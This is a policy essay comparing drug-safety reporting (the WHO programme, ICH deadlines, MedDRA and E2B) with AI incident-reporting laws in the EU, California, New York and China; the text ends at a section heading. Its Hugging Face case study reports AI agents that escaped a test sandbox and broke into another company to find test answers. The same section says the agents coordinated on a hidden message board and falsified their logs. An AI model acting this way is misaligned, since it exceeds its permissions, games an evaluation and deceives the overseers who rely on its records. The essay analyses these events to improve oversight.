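# What cross-border AI incident reporting could learn from international pharmacovigilance

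## How drug regulators pool reports of harm, and why AI policy looks to them

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they are on sale. Most countries have an office for it, and since 1968 a growing number of these offices have pooled their reports of suspected harm through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme. Writers on AI policy have begun to study this arrangement because AI poses a similar problem. AI systems reach millions of people after limited testing, and some of the harm appears only after release, not always in the country where the systems were built.

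Regulators need to monitor medicines after approval mainly because trials are too small to reliably reveal rare harms. Studies before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, according to Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%, chance of including no such case. If a case does occur, the investigators have little way to tell whether the drug caused it. Once a million people take the drug, it will injure about a hundred of them. Trials also often exclude vulnerable patients and may end before slow harms appear, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*.

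### Thalidomide and the programme of 1968

Governments made no systematic international effort to address drug safety until after thalidomide, which its sellers promoted to pregnant women. WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002) recounts that the drug caused congenital deformities in many thousands of children.

Individual doctors raised the alarm about thalidomide. In 1961 an Australian, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, which normally affect about 1.5% of babies, had affected as many as 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug. At about the same time Widukind Lenz voiced the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting in Germany, and the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported it. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) treats McBride's letter as the model for what came next, since it already contained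 the elements of a modern report of suspected harm. But there was no office to collect such reports. Britain set one up in 1964 with the Yellow Card, a standard form on which doctors could report a suspected reaction.

Setting up an international system took a little longer. In 1963 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for rapid exchange of information on adverse reactions. Five years later WHO began a ten-country pilot project that became the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring ("the WHO programme"). All ten countries already had national systems, according to *WHODrug*, an article on the programme's dictionary of medicines, so the pilot could pool their reports without designing a drug safety system from scratch. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a non-profit foundation in Sweden, has run the programme's operations since 1978.

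### The path of a case report

If a woman's skin blisters two weeks after she starts a new epilepsy drug, she or her doctor can report it. She can also complain to the manufacturer, which has a legal duty to pass on serious cases. This is called spontaneous reporting, because people send reports when they think something is worth reporting, rather than as part of a planned study. The blistering is an adverse event, which means any harmful event that follows use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.

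The record of her case is called a case report, and it covers one suspected adverse event in one patient. It gives the drug, the dose, the treatment dates, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, the reaction and its outcome, and any other medicines she was taking. The report goes to the national centre, which collects such reports for her country. *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*, a study that used the pooled data, describes how staff at national centres review reports before sending them to Uppsala. There, her report enters VigiBase, the programme's global database.

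Some countries' national centres report every adverse event to VigiBase, while others first assess each case and report only those in which they suspect the product caused the event. Each country also decides what to submit and when, as Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects* explains.

Countries share reports because a pattern of harm may not show up in one country's data. Say the liver-damaging drug has 100,000 users in each of twenty countries. It injures about ten people in each, and if doctors report one injury in ten, each national centre receives a single report. Few regulators would act on that, but twenty matching reports in one database would be more likely to prompt action. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Safety in numbers* describes the programme's purpose in similar terms, as alerting countries to harm that their local data might not reveal.

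UMC sends signals back to the national centres. A signal is information suggesting a possible new causal link between a product and a harm that deserves investigation. UMC's statistical software picks out drug and event combinations that stand out from the rest of the database, and an international panel of clinical experts judges whether they are valid and clinically important. UMC has no regulatory authority, so each national regulator decides whether to change the label, warn doctors, withdraw the product or wait.

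Few suspicions of harm reach a regulator's committee. The European Union runs its own screening alongside the WHO programme. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail during 2025. That year the Agency's safety committee took up 60 confirmed signals, of which the staff had validated 33 and member states 27.

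### What the pooled reports cannot show

A report in VigiBase records a suspicion that a medicine caused harm. UMC compares it to raising a flag to request an investigation. The investigation often finds no link. When millions of people take a medicine, some will have a stroke in the following week that they would have had anyway, and a single case report seldom contains enough information to distinguish these strokes from any that the medicine caused.

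The database cannot give rates either. The number of reports about a drug and an event is roughly

reports ≈ (people exposed × risk × share of harms that someone reports) + coincidences

and VigiBase supplies only the left-hand side. If drug A has 400 reports of liver failure and drug B has 40, A looks worse. But if A has four million users and B has 40,000, then B is ten times as dangerous, assuming that doctors report both equally and coincidences are few. They may well not report both equally. Bechtel, in *WHO Database Keeps Track of Adverse Drug Reactions*, passes on WHO's warnings that publicity can influence the reports and that, without the number of patients exposed, nobody can calculate a frequency. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attaches the same caution to its own data and adds that it has not verified the reports, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined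 adverse event monitoring system*.

McBride could compare the rate of malformations among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide with the usual rate, because he had a group of exposed patients to count. A modern analyst with millions of reports pooled from many countries has much broader coverage, but cannot calculate such a rate from these reports alone because they don't show how many people took the drug.

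### The present scale

In 2002 VigiBase held nearly three million case reports. Barrett and colleagues report that by January 2026 it held 44 million, from member organisations across 160 countries. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) reports that about 70% of the total has arrived since 2016, partly because of COVID-19 vaccination. The programme's members now cover about 99% of the world's population but contribute unevenly. Excluding COVID-19 vaccine reports, 43.7% of the reports in VigiBase come from the Americas and 1.6% from WHO's African region.

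Several national and regional databases are large in their own right:

- EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases, since one case can generate several reports.
- FAERS, the FDA's database for medicines, held 26.3 million reports at the end of 2025; in March 2026 the FDA moved its data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.
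- VAERS, the American vaccine database, held 2.7 million, and the FDA now displays its reports on the same platform.
- JADER, the Japanese database, held 0.9 million, most of them from physicians, whereas consumers are the largest group of reporters in FAERS.

These figures overlap and nobody should add them up. More than half of the reports in FAERS also sit in VigiBase.

### What counts as an AI incident, and who keeps the records

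An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, though each law defines the term more narrowly. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. For example, hospital software might misread a unit and recommend ten times the right dose of insulin. If the patient receives the dose and falls into a coma, that is an incident. If a nurse notices in time, it is a near miss. The same fault, still undiscovered in the software of forty other hospitals, is a hazard.

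The drug system is less useful for near misses and hazards, because a case report begins with something that has happened to a patient. Aviation may be a closer precedent for these. NASA, the American space agency, runs a confidential system on behalf of the civil aviation regulator for people in aviation to report safety incidents.

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase, only a handful of public collections that draw largely on the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, usually links to press articles, and groups articles about the same event under one entry. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also includes disputes about a system, whether or not anyone can point to an injury. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses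 a machine learning model to scan news reports for incidents and compile information on their severity.

A doctor who fills in a Yellow Card has seen the patient and answers set questions about dose and timing, whereas a journalist writes about what readers will find interesting and may never learn which version of a model was running or what the user had typed. The press can miss a dull error that a benefits office repeats ten thousand times, or a serious one that a company discovers and fixes in private. Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014, but nobody knows what fraction of the real total this is, or whether the fraction is rising. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does credit the OECD's tool with reaching a broad audience.

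### How the comparison with drugs entered AI policy

Explicit borrowing from drug safety began in medicine. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Three years later, Balendran and colleagues built on the term by asking what five drug safety practices would look like for AI in a hospital: evaluation after approval, case reporting, standard data, causality assessment (a graded judgement of how likely it is that the product caused the event) and telling users what has gone wrong.

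Their most concrete proposal is for case reporting. Reports on AI errors, they write, typically consist of automatic logs, which record each step the software took but little about the clinic around it. They want anyone in contact with the system, including patients, to be able to report errors. Each report would give the version of the software, the hardware, the steps that prepared the data, any other system that affected the model's output, and the sequence of events before the error. To find the cause, they suggest trying to reproduce the failure and then removing components one at a time.

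One objection to comparing AI systems with drugs is that a pill is simple and fixed, while an AI system is neither. Balendran and colleagues point out that doctors widely prescribe some drugs without a good understanding of how they work, so opacity alone does not invalidate the comparison. Changes to the product are a harder problem. Regulators have mostly approved "locked" medical AI, which does not change after approval, so two reports about the same version concern the same product. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot that its developer revises every few weeks. The paper also only makes proposals, and does not test whether hospitals would file such reports or learn much from them.

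The California report, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024 and published in June 2025, brought the comparison to general-purpose AI. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and devotes a chapter to adverse event reporting. The term comes from medicine, but Bommasani and colleagues draw as much on aviation, road vehicles and cybersecurity. They write that a government setting up such a system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can see it.

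They recommend that developers be required to report and users be free to, and that reports go to agencies that already know the field concerned. They also recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, because over-inclusive criteria have flooded other systems with unhelpful reports. A narrow list makes it harder to achieve one of the benefits they claim, that regulators would learn of harms they had not thought to specify, so they propose reviewing the reports often and widening the criteria as needed. Spontaneous drug reporting instead accepts vague suspicions and sorts them later, which is feasible only because national centres and UMC have the staff and methods to do it. That capacity is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars for handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States over ten years.

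Most of this work stays inside a hospital system or a single jurisdiction. There is much less research on what one government should tell another, which is a harder question. Bommasani and colleagues find that reporting works well where regulators and industry share an interest in the risk, but note that compliance is low in some systems even where the law requires reports. A legislature can threaten to penalise a company that doesn't report, but it has no such power over a foreign government. The WHO programme has had to rely since 1968 on members that decide for themselves what to send.

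## When a report is due: thresholds and deadlines for drugs and for AI

A government can share only the incidents it knows about, and it often learns of them because the law requires companies to report them. Drug regulators in the largest markets take much of the wording of their reporting rules from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry agree on common technical guidelines. ICH's E2A guideline, from 1994, covers drugs still in trials and contains the standard definition of a "serious" event. Its E2D guideline, from 2003, adapted the same definitions to drugs on sale. ICH adopted a revised E2D in September 2025. The revision took effect in the EU in March 2026, and the FDA issued it in the US that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). The final text differs only slightly from the 2024 draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts E2D(R1)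 guideline*.

### What makes a drug report valid

A case report needs four elements before a company can submit it to any regulator, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025):

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected product
- at least one adverse event, or one of a few related observations such as an overdose

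Suppose a pharmacist phones a manufacturer about a man in his sixties who took its new blood thinner and vomited blood that night. The call contains all four elements of a valid report. The company should ask for the dose, the man's medical history and any evidence that the drug caused the bleeding, but the report is valid without them.

A patient is "identifiable" if the company has enough information to indicate that a specific patient exists, such as an age, a sex or a set of initials. A name is not required. "A few patients felt sick" does not meet this condition, and neither does a complaint from a social media username with nothing else to suggest a real person behind it. The reporter can ask to remain anonymous, provided the company knows that a real person made the report. If the reporter heard the story from someone else, the company should try to confirm that the patient and an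 original source exist.

A report can be due without proof that the drug caused the event. When a doctor or patient contacts a company unprompted, the guideline treats the contact itself as an expression of suspicion, even if the person says nothing about the cause. This makes sense because people seldom call a drug company about events they consider unrelated to its drug. The assumption is weaker when the company asked for the information, for example in a study whose staff question every participant about their health. If every cold in a study of 5,000 people counted as a suspected reaction, the reports would be useless. For these solicited reports, either the reporter or the company must therefore first judge that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility.

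### Seriousness, surprise and the 15-day clock

An adverse event is serious if it kills the patient, is life-threatening, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves a lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Seriousness depends on these outcomes rather than on how intense the symptoms are, so a mild stroke that puts someone in hospital is serious, while a severe headache that passes by evening usually is not. Companies must also use medical judgement to include important events outside the list, such as convulsions that doctors treat without admitting the patient. An event counts as life-threatening only if the patient was in danger of dying at the time. A reaction that might have killed if it had been worse does not qualify.

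An event is unexpected if the product's label does not mention it, or mentions only a milder or less specific form. If the label lists hepatitis and a patient's liver fails within days, the company should treat the liver failure as unexpected. A death is unexpected unless the label warns that the reaction can kill. Known side effects of similar drugs do not automatically count as expected. A company that is unsure whether an event is expected must treat it as unexpected.

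Companies must report cases that are both serious and unexpected to the regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after "day zero". Day zero is when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to establish the four elements, even if a safety committee has not yet met. If new medical information arrives later, a new reporting period starts for the follow-up report. A case that first looked minor becomes urgent on the day the company learns that it was serious. For trials, E2A sets a shorter deadline of seven days for an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, with eight more days to complete the report.

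Drug rules require very little evidence for a report but reserve the fast deadline for serious and unexpected events. A company must report an unexplained death within 15 days even if it only weakly suspects the drug, but it can take longer to report a well-documented rash that the label already mentions.

Drug regulators have never fully agreed on what companies must report or when. The EU requires companies to report every serious suspected reaction within 15 days, whether or not the label mentions it, and non-serious ones from within Europe within 90 days. The United States applies the 15-day deadline only to events that are both serious and unexpected, and companies send the rest in periodic batches, quarterly for a new drug's first three years and then annually. Japan gives companies 15 days for deaths and for serious reactions missing from the label, and 30 days for most other serious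 reactions. Some regions require reports of adverse events, while others require only reports of suspected reactions. A report of the same hospital admission can reach the European database in two weeks and the FDA several months later. Countries have still pooled their reports because they share a minimum definition of a report.

### The AI laws as they stood in December 2026

Legislators writing AI rules have often chosen similar deadlines to those for drugs, and quite different thresholds.

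| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the system runs on the provider's own general-purpose model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
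| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the general-purpose AI code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Duty in application since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
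| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same group of developers | The same incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force from 1 January 2027 |
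| China, generative AI measures | Providers of generative AI services | Illegal content | The competent authorities | Promptly, with no fixed number of days | In force since August 2023 |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of networks, including AI companies | Cybersecurity incidents above a set grade of severity | Cyberspace authorities, or sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force since November 2025 |

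The dates in the first row are recent because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and border control, in an amending law published on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new start dates. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The same amendment gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole supervision of systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A report about a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would go to the AI Office instead of a national office.

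Companies are still waiting for some details. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, 2025). That December, it said it would develop guidelines on incident reporting in 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025).

California's threshold is much higher than the EU's. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

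- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over a billion dollars of property in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
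- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's legislature copied this list almost word for word into *§ 1420. Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a broader version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To prepare for enforcement, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, and the new office opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

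In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's rule is closer to the drug industry's day zero, because a company cannot delay the deadline just by taking a long time to decide whether an incident occurred. Article 73 has elements of both, requiring a provider to report immediately once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

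China's 2023 measures concern a different kind of event. They require AI companies to give users a channel for complaints and to report illegal content to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Illegal content in China includes political speech that an American agency would have no reason to record. China's cybersecurity measures are closer to what other governments mean by an incident, and their deadlines are the shortest in the table, but they apply to AI companies as network operators and are not specific to AI. If China and the United States exchanged every report their AI laws require, the two sets would have little in common.

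As of early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, though several proposals were before Congress. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, has incident reporting among its core parts, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For now, American developers report to states, and more states may start requiring reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

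### The Hugging Face breach

These thresholds can be applied to a real incident from the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, as Arnold and Llerena recount in a commentary first published by Lawfare.

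KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers, and kept the models in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's internal computers until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

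METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The statute supports him on most points. The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control don't apply because the attack injured nobody, and the harm was far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

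It is less clear whether the provision on deception applies, since the agents did falsify logs. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that agents trying to cheat on an exam did not show this. When in doubt, a drug company must assume that an event is unexpected. SB 53 has no corresponding rule, so a developer in doubt can decide not to report.

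New York's law, which has a shorter deadline, would not have helped. It was not yet in force, and its definition has the same gaps, so it would not have required a report anyway. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day deadline and no requirement that anyone be hurt.

Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. California's law did not cover these incidents either.

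### GovAI's diagnosis

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026 for a research organisation on AI governance, uses the breach to examine both American and European rules. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reports. In California the threshold was too high. In the EU a report arrived, but the rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara makes seven recommendations:

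1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
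7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would change the threshold and bear most directly on Hugging Face. California's reporting form already covers whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and New York's will too. But neither state's law covers a model that escapes from a test and hurts nobody, unless the narrow provision on deception applies. Drug companies have no close equivalent, because a tablet cannot leave the laboratory by itself and injure someone. Rules that begin at the point of sale work for medicines sold to patients but would miss some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026.

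The third and seventh recommendations concern what happens after a report arrives. Outside investigators examined the OpenAI breach, but only on terms that the company accepted. Mission Local reports that they agreed to limit themselves to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the failure.

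California may adopt some of this. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to act on them. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, has also called for a tougher SB 53.

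### How low should the threshold be?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many incidents companies should report.

The argument for a low threshold is that it gives early warning. OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Other hints were already public. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape an isolated system. The model escaped, then built its own route to the wider internet without being asked. A regulator that received near-miss reports from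 every developer could have seen that sandboxes were failing at more than one company.

This argument has a weakness: OpenAI already had the warning signs and carried on, though it knew its own systems better than any state office could. A report to Sacramento might have gone unread. The stronger reason to collect near misses is that other people can use them. A developer that learns how a rival's sandbox failed can check its own package service the same day.

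A low reporting threshold would produce a large volume of reports. Suppose one developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 exceeds its permissions. That makes 100 events a day, or 36,500 a year. If one event in a thousand points to a dangerous fault, the regulator must find about 37 important reports among 36,500. At an hour each, reading them would occupy about 20 full-time staff for this one company. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would lead to the same difficulty, because agents carry out so many tasks that even rare misbehaviour happens often. A company could also legally hide an important report among trivial ones.

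Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of harms for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, has a similar concern. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) emphasizes getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors". The Forum's members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in filing fewer, but an agency that cannot read the reports it already receives gains nothing from more of them. Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation.

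Fear of punishment makes it even harder to make a low threshold work. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because people stop volunteering information if it may lead to a fine. One answer is to run several channels, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A government could require reports of grave AI incidents and offer a protected channel for near misses. Kara would require reports of near misses too, and use safe harbours to reduce the fear of punishment. Aviation has long used protected reporting, but safe harbours for AI developers have only reached the stage of a proposed pilot.

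Drug rules set separate thresholds for evidence, severity and novelty, which suggests another way to control the volume of reports. AI laws could safely require very little evidence of causation, because an investigator can establish the cause later. They could then reserve the fast deadline for events that are grave or new, and let companies summarise the rest every few months. For example, a company would have to tell the regulator within days the first time an agent forged its own logs, but could include yet another case of a user tricking a chatbot with a known phrase in its next summary.

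It is hard to decide what counts as new. Regulators approve a drug's label, but an AI developer writes its own system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and known faults. A developer could write that its model "may attempt to circumvent controls" and then treat every later escape as expected. E2D's rules would help prevent this. An event that is worse or more specific than the label's description still counts as unexpected, so a vague warning about circumvention would not cover an attack on another company. If legislators also copied the rule on side effects of similar drugs, a developer could not treat a failure as expected merely because all language models are prone to it.

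### Four elements for an AI report

SB 53 prescribes a short form covering the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The last item requires a legal argument, whereas a pharmacist who reports a bleeding patient never has to explain why the case meets a statutory definition. Members of the public can also file through the state's portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they can hardly judge whether a model has materially increased a catastrophic risk. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

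A minimum closer to the drug one would ask for facts that a witness can supply.

| Drug report | AI equivalent | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient | A person, organisation or computer system that the event affected; not required for a near miss | Some evidence that the affected party exists, without making its name public |
| Identifiable reporter | A person with first-hand knowledge, such as a user, a victim, an employee or an outside tester | A way to confirm that the person is real, and protection for employees |
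| Suspected product | The suspected AI system, with its developer and version if known | Agents that investigators can trace, and logs that developers must keep |
| Adverse event | One specific event in which the system did harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it | An agreed list of limits, such as leaving a sandbox or disabling a monitor |

Hugging Face could have supplied most of this on 16 July. It was both the affected organisation and the reporter, and it could describe the intrusion in detail, but it could not name the product. A drug report without a suspected product is invalid, and a strict copy of that rule would have prevented Hugging Face from filing a valid report until OpenAI came forward five days later. An AI incident reporting system should therefore accept "unidentified AI agent" as a provisional answer and leave the regulator to ask developers whether the agent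 is theirs. Better tracing, Kara's fourth recommendation, would make that answer less common.

The exception for near misses has a precedent in medicine. Some regions require a report even when a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before the patient takes it. In that case, E2D doesn't require an identifiable patient but still requires the other three elements. A report about an AI agent that left its sandbox but affected nothing outside it could follow the same pattern.

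Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, which makes it less clear who the reporter is, since an automatic alert is not a witness. Such an alert resembles a solicited report, because the company was looking for problems and much of what it finds will be insignificant. The drug rule for solicited reports would fit here. An employee would review the alert, judge whether it is at least reasonably possible that the model misbehaved, and put their name to the report. The clock could start when the employee has the basic facts, with a limit on how long an alert may go unread. Otherwise, a company could postpone day zero by leaving its alerts unopened.

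Some important information would still not fit in a case report. If hiring software rejects slightly more women than it should, no single applicant can show that it harmed her, and the fault appears only in the totals. If a developer finds in a test that its model gives dangerously good advice on growing a pathogen, nothing has happened to anyone. Drug companies face the same problem when an animal study suggests that a medicine causes cancer. Under E2D, they must tell regulators as soon as possible, separately from case reports, about any finding that may change the balance of risk and benefit. In California and New York, large AI developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A developer that discovered such a danger the day after sending its summary could wait until the next one to report it, unless it decided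 that a written update was appropriate.

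## Shared vocabulary and report format

A woman in Osaka and a man in Ohio both feel sick after taking the same tablet. Their regulators set different deadlines and work in different languages, but UMC can count the two cases together in VigiBase because both reports follow common standards. The name of the event comes from MedDRA, a medical dictionary, and the name of the product from WHODrug, a dictionary of medicines. Each report uses E2B, an electronic format that sets its data fields. A country can adopt all of these standards and keep its own rules on what companies must report and when.

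### How MedDRA names an event

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, has more than 80,000 terms at five levels. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* uses "queasy" as its example.

| Level | Term | What the level contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Queasy | Wording close to what people write in reports |
| Preferred term | Nausea | A single medical concept |
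| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | Closely related concepts |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | A broader family of those groups |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | One of 27 top-level classes, most of them parts of the body |

The coder, usually an employee of the drug company or the national centre, picks the lowest level term that best fits the report. MedDRA's editors have already fixed the links above it, so software can fill in the other four levels. The second level groups different wordings under one term. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) lists "joint inflammation" as a lowest level term under Arthritis. "Bilateral otitis externa", an inflammation of both outer ears, comes under Otitis externa. These last two terms differ slightly in meaning, but MedDRA treats them as synonyms so that analysts can count them together.

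Every term also has a number that is the same in every language, so an analyst who reads no Japanese can count reports that a coder in Tokyo prepared. For example, a cross-listing of medical vocabularies by Helmholtz Munich lists "Gastrointestinal disorders" as 10017947.

Some events belong in more than one class. Influenza, for example, is both an infection and a respiratory disease. MedDRA gives each preferred term one primary class to prevent double counting, but the term can also appear in others. For conditions that go by many names, the editors publish groups of preferred terms called Standardised MedDRA Queries. The broad query for interstitial lung disease, a family of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs, contains 83 terms.

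### How WHODrug and E2B record the rest

UMC maintains WHODrug, which standardizes product names roughly as MedDRA standardizes terms for events. One patient may report Tylenol in Chicago and another Panadol in London, and WHODrug links both brand names to paracetamol. It also maps medicines to an international classification by use and chemistry, so an analyst can search for one brand, every product with the same active substance, or a whole class of drugs.

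An E2B report combines these codes with the facts of the case. In the current version, R3, its main parts are:

- **Case number.** The sender's own identifier and a worldwide number that stays with the case when other organisations pass it on.
- **Source and sender.** The person who first reported the event and the organisation that is sending the report.
- **Patient.** Age, sex, medical history and similar details.
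- **Event.** The reporter's own words in the original language, a translation, the MedDRA code and the version of MedDRA that the coder used.
- **Product.** The name as the reporter gave it, and whether the reporter suspects the product or the patient merely took it at the same time.

Oracle's *E2B(R3) dictionary* lists the event and product fields. Keeping the reporter's words next to the code lets a later analyst check the coder's choice or recode the case when the dictionary improves.

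Two other features matter for countries with different laws. The ICH (2013) implementation guide lets the sender mark a missing value as unknown, not applicable or protected by privacy law. A separate field records whether the case meets the *local* criteria for an urgent report. A French company and an American one may fill in that field differently for the same hospital admission, but the rest of their reports can still match.

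### Who maintains the standards

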